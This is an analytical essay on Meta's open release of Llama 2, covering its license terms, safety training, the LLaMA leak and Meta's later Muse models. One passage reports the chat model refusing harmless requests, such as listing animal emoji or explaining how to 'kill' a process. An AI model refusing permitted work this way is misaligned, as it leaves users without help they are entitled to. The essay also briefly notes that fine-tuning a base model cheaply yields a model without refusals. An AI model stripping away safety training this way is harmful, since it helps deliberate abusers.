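Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July 2023, six weeks after the senators' letter. Although the senators had accused Meta of letting LLaMA spread too freely, Meta allowed nearly everyone to use Llama 2, build products on it and share copies. It also did much more safety work than it had for LLaMA in February, though mainly on the chat versions.

### What changed between February and July

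The last column lists the senators' questions that each change bears on.

| | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting the weights | Form, for researchers only | Form, with no research purpose required; also through Microsoft, Amazon and Hugging Face | 1 |
| Commercial use | Forbidden | Allowed, except for companies with over 700 million monthly users | None |
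| Passing on copies | Only for the recipient's own research | Allowed if the license goes with them | 1, in the opposite direction |
| Forbidden uses | A short list in the license | A separate acceptable use policy | 2, in part |
| Safety training | None | Chat versions only | 3 |
| Testing | Four tests of toxicity, bias and truthfulness | Also attacks on the chat versions by Meta's staff and outside firms | 7 |
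| Documentation | Full list of data sources | More on safety, no list of data sources | 7 and 8 |

People who wanted the weights directly from Meta still had to fill in a form and wait for approval. In the podcast episode *Llama 2*, recorded just after the release, Willison called this "kind of stupid". He had already put a copy on his laptop that afternoon and expected every version to be available without a waiting list within 48 hours.

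Approved users were free to share the Llama 2 files, so the request form could no longer keep other people out. Meta's *Llama 2 Community License Agreement* (2023) required users who shared the files only to include the license and a short copyright notice, and to follow Meta's rules on use. Somebody who posted Llama 2 as a torrent with those two texts attached would probably have complied with the license, whereas posting LLaMA the same way four months earlier had breached its license on almost any reading.

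A company needed separate permission from Meta if its products had more than 700 million monthly users, and Meta could refuse for any reason. The limit applied only to user numbers in the calendar month before the release. A startup that passed 700 million users two years later would keep its rights, and a company above the limit in June 2023 would still need permission even if it later shrank. In effect, the clause restricted only companies that were already very large. Google and Microsoft were both far above the limit, but Microsoft was Meta's preferred partner for the release and offered Llama 2 through its cloud service.

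It's hard to see this as a safety measure, since the excluded companies had some of the largest security teams in the world.

The license also forbade using Llama 2 or its output to improve any other large language model. A developer could train Llama 2, but not Falcon, on text that Llama 2 had written. Stanford had made Alpaca by training a model on the output of an OpenAI model, so Meta knew how little the method cost.

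The new license was more lenient about termination. Meta could end the LLaMA license at any time by giving notice, but it can end the Llama 2 license only if the user breaks it. Few businesses would build a product on a model they could lose the right to use at any time. However, users whose Llama 2 license ends must delete the files, which the LLaMA license did not require.

The acceptable use policy prohibits fraud, spam and disinformation by name, which LLaMA's license did not do. The senators had worried about spam and fraud, but the policy may not have been a response to them, since most AI companies already had similar rules. Meta had no better way to enforce its rules on somebody's home computer than it had in February.

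#### Safety training and its limits

Meta trained the chat versions partly on human judgments. People compared pairs of answers, and Meta used their choices to train two other models that score answers, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Meta then trained the chat model to write answers that score highly. Separate scores make sense because the safest answer is often a refusal, which is seldom helpful. The hosts of the *Llama 2* podcast put the cost of the human comparisons at about $20 million.

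The model sometimes refused harmless requests. When Willison asked it for all the animal emoji, it refused on the grounds that this would be disrespectful. Alessio Fanelli, one of the hosts, had seen a tweet in which it would not explain how to "kill" a process, a programming term for stopping a program.

Meta also reported that its own staff and paid outside firms had red-teamed the models, writing hostile prompts to find weaknesses. Meta had trained a version with 34 billion weights but held it back because, according to Fanelli's summary of the paper, there had not been enough time to red-team it. A chart in the paper showed this version as roughly twice as unsafe as the others. Withholding it denied little to people with bad intentions, because LLaMA-33B had been in the torrent since March.

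In its launch statement, Meta mentioned red-teaming only for the chat versions, and it released the base versions on the same day. A scammer who wanted a model that wouldn't refuse requests could download a base model and fine-tune it on Alpaca's public examples for about $100. The safety work therefore protected ordinary users of the chat versions, and businesses that didn't want their products to insult customers, much better than it protected scammers' targets, even though the senators had asked mainly about deliberate abuse.

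The research paper, *Llama 2*, improved on LLaMA's documentation by explaining the fine-tuning and safety tests at length. It also states that the training data included nothing from Meta's own products, which answers the senators' eighth question. For LLaMA, Meta had published a list of data sources and their proportions, which RedPajama used to copy the training data. Meta published no such list for Llama 2, and Willison suspected that lawsuits were part of the reason. The comedian Sarah Silverman was suing Meta over a collection of about 190,000 pirated ebooks that Meta had used for the first model.

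#### Why a match doesn't show that the letter worked

Several of these changes match something the senators asked about, but Meta must have started on most of them before 6 June. Its model card for Llama 2 gives the training dates as January to July 2023. The six weeks between the letter and the release were too short to plan, buy and use $20 million of human comparisons, and by mid-June the press was already reporting that Meta was preparing a commercial version.

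The letter could have influenced things that Meta could still change late, such as the wording of the use policy or the decision to hold back the 34-billion-parameter version, but there is no direct evidence that it did. On the central question of who should have the weights, Meta moved away from what the senators seemed to want.

### Whether the leak explains the decision

In March 2023, in the statement attributed to Joelle Pineau, Meta was still defending LLaMA's restricted release. Its July launch statement for Llama 2 doesn't mention the leak. Nick Clegg's remark that keeping LLaMA behind closed doors had felt like Swiss cheese suggests that the leak taught Meta restriction was pointless, but he made it in 2024, when Meta had been defending open release for a year.

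The reasoning also has a gap, because the leak gives no reason to prefer an open release to a closed one. Nobody could recall LLaMA by July, but Llama 2 was a new model, and Meta could have kept it on its own servers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The leak was evidence against sending complete copies to thousands of people and expecting all of them to keep the files private. A company can avoid this by either closing its next model or opening it.

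In a July 2024 essay, Zuckerberg extended the argument to closed models, writing that adversaries could easily steal models that fit on a thumb drive. If he was right, Meta could not have relied on its own servers to keep Llama 2 from a foreign intelligence service, but it could still have kept the model from most scammers, who can't break into Meta.

#### Developer demand

Demand explains the commercial terms better. At the launch, Meta wrote that it had been "blown away by the huge demand" for LLaMA and by what researchers had built on it. That statement does date from the time, although companies usually say similar things when they launch a product. Meta's evidence was the 100,000 requests submitted through its own form. The leak may have increased that number through publicity, or reduced it because people with the torrent didn't need to apply.

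Meta learned from the leak what people outside research laboratories would do with the weights, which it could not learn from the form. In the Google memo that became public in May 2023, Sernau called Meta the "one clear winner" because the leak had brought it "an entire planet's worth of free labor". Programs such as llama.cpp were built around the design of Meta's model, so Meta could use the improvements directly.

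Businesses couldn't legally join in until Meta changed the license. Meta had evidently led people to expect a version businesses could use, since Willison said in July that the company had "kept their promise" of one. The new license suited this purpose well because it gave businesses rights that Meta couldn't withdraw at will, while its ban on using Llama 2 to improve other models discouraged them from helping Meta's competitors.

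#### Plans from before the leak

Some people at Meta had favored open release since before LLaMA existed. About six weeks after ChatGPT came out, LeCun warned Zuckerberg that Meta had to match OpenAI's technology, according to The New York Times (2023). LeCun had long argued that open release would attract outside developers, who would improve Meta's models faster than Meta could alone and help it catch up. The Paris team that built LLaMA, then called Genesis, had also wanted to release it openly.

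So the argument from developer demand was already circulating inside Meta in January. But the *Times* published its account in December and relied partly on unnamed sources, who knew by then that Llama 2 had succeeded.

Zuckerberg and LeCun also spoke publicly about openness before July. On an earnings call in late April 2023, Zuckerberg told investors that if Meta helped to create an open ecosystem, much of the industry would standardize on Meta's tools and improve them. In May, LeCun told the *Times*, "The platform that will win will be the open one." Both spoke after the leak, so their statements can't show what Meta would have done without it.

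Thomas Scialom, who led the work on Llama 2, described its origins in the 2024 Latent Space interview *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4*. He had been working on Galactica, the scientific model whose demo Meta withdrew after three days. ChatGPT appeared two weeks after Galactica, and Meta's leaders wanted an equivalent as soon as possible. Scialom's team was already collecting human judgments for a version of Galactica that would follow instructions, but the backlash led Meta not to release it. The team then moved on to Llama 2, starting from LLaMA, with the full support of Meta's leaders.

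Scialom doesn't mention the leak in his account of how the project began. This is good evidence that Meta would have built something like Llama 2 anyway. It is weaker evidence about the license, because he was talking about training and, as a researcher, may have had little say in the legal terms.

Meta's enthusiasm for openness doesn't fully explain why it went so much further with Llama 2 than before. It had restricted both OPT-175B and LLaMA, so some person or department at Meta had been arguing successfully for caution but had lost that argument by July.

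The leak may have helped the case for an open release. It made the model available to anyone, as Meta's lawyers had feared an open release would. By July, the best-known official response in the United States was a letter with no penalty attached, and no serious crime had been publicly traced to LLaMA. An executive who favored openness could have cited these facts. Nobody at Meta appears to have described the decision in these terms, so this is a guess.

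ChatGPT was probably a bigger cause of Llama 2 than the leak. It came before the leak, and it explains the hurry, the chat versions and Zuckerberg's interest. The leak most likely made it easier for Meta to do what several of its leaders already wanted, and showed them how much free development they would get by doing it.

### The leak as a precedent

People outside Meta also drew lessons from the leak, which had been an unplanned trial of open release. Supporters of open release could ask what had gone wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan had proposed much the same test in March. In July, Meta made the broader argument that dozens of language models had already been released and were "driving progress".

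The trial, which lasted the 137 days between the leak and Llama 2, was too short to prove much. If LLaMA had caused serious incidents at random, at an average rate of *r* a year, and investigators had noticed every one, the probability of seeing none in *t* years would be e^(−*rt*). Here *t* is 0.375.

| Average incidents a year | Chance of seeing none in 137 days |
|---|---|
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 47% |
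| 4 | 22% |
| 8 | 5% |

Even at a rate of two serious incidents a year, Meta had almost an even chance of reaching July without one. Investigators would also have missed some incidents, and criminals needed time to learn how to use the model, so the quiet months were even weaker evidence than that chance suggests. They did show that anyone who had expected an immediate flood of visible disasters was wrong.

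Three and three-quarter years have now passed, which gives much better evidence about LLaMA. That evidence doesn't transfer easily to stronger models, because a model that can't do something dangerous will have a clean record however long people wait.

Critics of open release emphasized that Meta could not get the files back. The *Times* took the same view in December 2023, writing that Meta had "lost control of its chatbot" and that its lawyers' worst fears might come true. As an example, the article said Stanford researchers had shown how easily the system produced racist material. This demonstrated what the model could do, but it wasn't a case of someone being harmed.

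The argument that a release is irreversible is stronger when applied to repairs. In its launch statement, Meta said openness was safer because thousands of outsiders would test the models and help fix problems. This works for ordinary software, whose users install updates because the flaws put them at risk. But when a language model's flaw is that it helps with fraud, the copies that most need replacing belong to fraudsters, who have every reason to keep them, and LLaMA's torrent showed that they could. Meta promised updated versions of the Llama 2 chat models, but it could not replace the copies people already had.

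However, the leak had already greatly reduced the value of waiting. A developer that might learn something alarming in the next six months has a reason to delay an irreversible release. But LLaMA-65B could no longer be recalled, and *Llama 2* reports a score of 68.9% on MMLU for the largest new base model, compared with 63.4% for LLaMA-65B. Delaying the release would have withheld only that 5.5-point improvement, plus whatever the chat training added.

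That reply helps Meta only because Meta failed to prevent the earlier leak. If a leak counts as a reason to release the next model, a careless developer has a better case for openness than a careful one. Regulators who accept the reply for Llama 2 would need some other way to discourage carelessness.

### Meta's course after Llama 2

Meta kept releasing open weights for nearly two years. It published Llama 3 in 2024 and Llama 4 in April 2025. Llama 4 was still the newest Llama when Meta listed it alongside its Muse models in 2026. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Meta’s Path To AI Relevance, According To Meta CTO Andrew Bosworth*, that Llama 4 had been a public disappointment. He said Meta had put all its best ideas into Llama 3 and had little left in development for the next model.

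Zuckerberg also came to sound more cautious about open source. In 2024 he wrote that it was "necessary for a positive AI future". A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced (Fortune, 2025).

Meta's releases in 2026 show how it applied that caution.

| Model | Date | Weights | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Closed | Meta's own apps, plus an API preview for selected partners |
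| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion weights | August 2026 | Open | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | Closed | Proprietary |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion weights | October 2026 | Open | Meta's own license, with limits on commercial use |

At its launch, Muse Spark was even less available than the paid models of Meta's rivals, according to Fortune (2026), though Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Meta released the weights of a Muse Spark model six months after the launch. Muse Glimmer came with freer terms than Llama 2. Hugging Face (2026) describes it as a smaller model distilled from Muse, meaning that Meta trained it on the larger model's output. Its Apache license doesn't limit the number of users or ban them from using it to improve other models.

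In its 2026 releases, Meta set tighter terms for more capable models. It had graded access to OPT in a similar way, but this time it kept its best model to itself instead of sending copies to approved researchers. These releases are consistent with a lasting lesson Meta may have learned from the leak about sharing weights with a limited group.

Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*). That policy doesn't fit the broader lesson that restriction is pointless, because a company that thought every model would leak would expect little security from withholding its best ones.

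#### Strategy or principle

Meta's interests have changed since 2023, which could explain its behavior without the leak. Zuckerberg wrote in his 2024 essay that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business, so giving them away cost it less than it would have cost OpenAI. By 2026 Meta was offering developers its models through its own API, and free weights could draw customers away from that API. Meta also doesn't need to publish its weights to get the benefit Bosworth described to Kantrowitz, which is that having a competitive model limits how much other companies can charge Meta for theirs.

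Meta started opening models again in August, and Fortune (2026) thought it hoped to stand out from rivals with closed models, win political support and reassure investors that it could still compete. Kitson notes that European law exempts genuinely open-source models from some documentation duties if they pose no systemic risk, which gives Meta another incentive. Glimmer looks like a better candidate for this exemption than Muse Spark Open, whose license restricts commercial use.

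Meta's arguments changed along with its position. Llama 2's license barred people from training other models on its output, but Meta dropped that ban in 2024. In August 2026, with Meta trailing its American rivals, Zuckerberg defended the practice as a matter of principle, saying people should be able to "learn from anything you can observe", according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026).

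His general case for openness also seems inconsistent with Meta's practice. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that only an extreme concentration of power could make AI safe. Kitson reports that he has also suggested it could be dangerous for competitors to keep their most powerful models secret, but Meta does the same with Muse Wonder.

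All this makes the 2023 decision look largely strategic, though a company can act strategically and also believe what it says about safety. LLaMA and Llama 2 were weak models, and a careful person could have favored opening them while wanting to keep a much stronger one closed. Meta shows signs of taking the difference seriously. Its *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that the model received extra safety training because open weights raise distinct concerns, and that it met the company's thresholds for release.

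The same announcement shows how much Meta has adopted the practices of people who ran the leaked model at home. Meta advertises that Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop Macs with a combined terabyte of memory. The model would need about 1.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so it must be quantized to fit. Meta also lists llama.cpp among the programs that can run it.

Commercial and safety motives would be easier to tell apart if Meta explained what makes Muse Wonder too risky to release openly. Meta has published no performance data for the model, according to Kitson, so outsiders can't judge whether it crosses any safety threshold or is simply too valuable to give away. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), Zuckerberg has said that Meta's independent board will have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether releases meet them. In 2023 the senators asked for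 rules on when a model should stay private. The board's review would come closer to meeting that request if it also covered the models Meta decides not to release.
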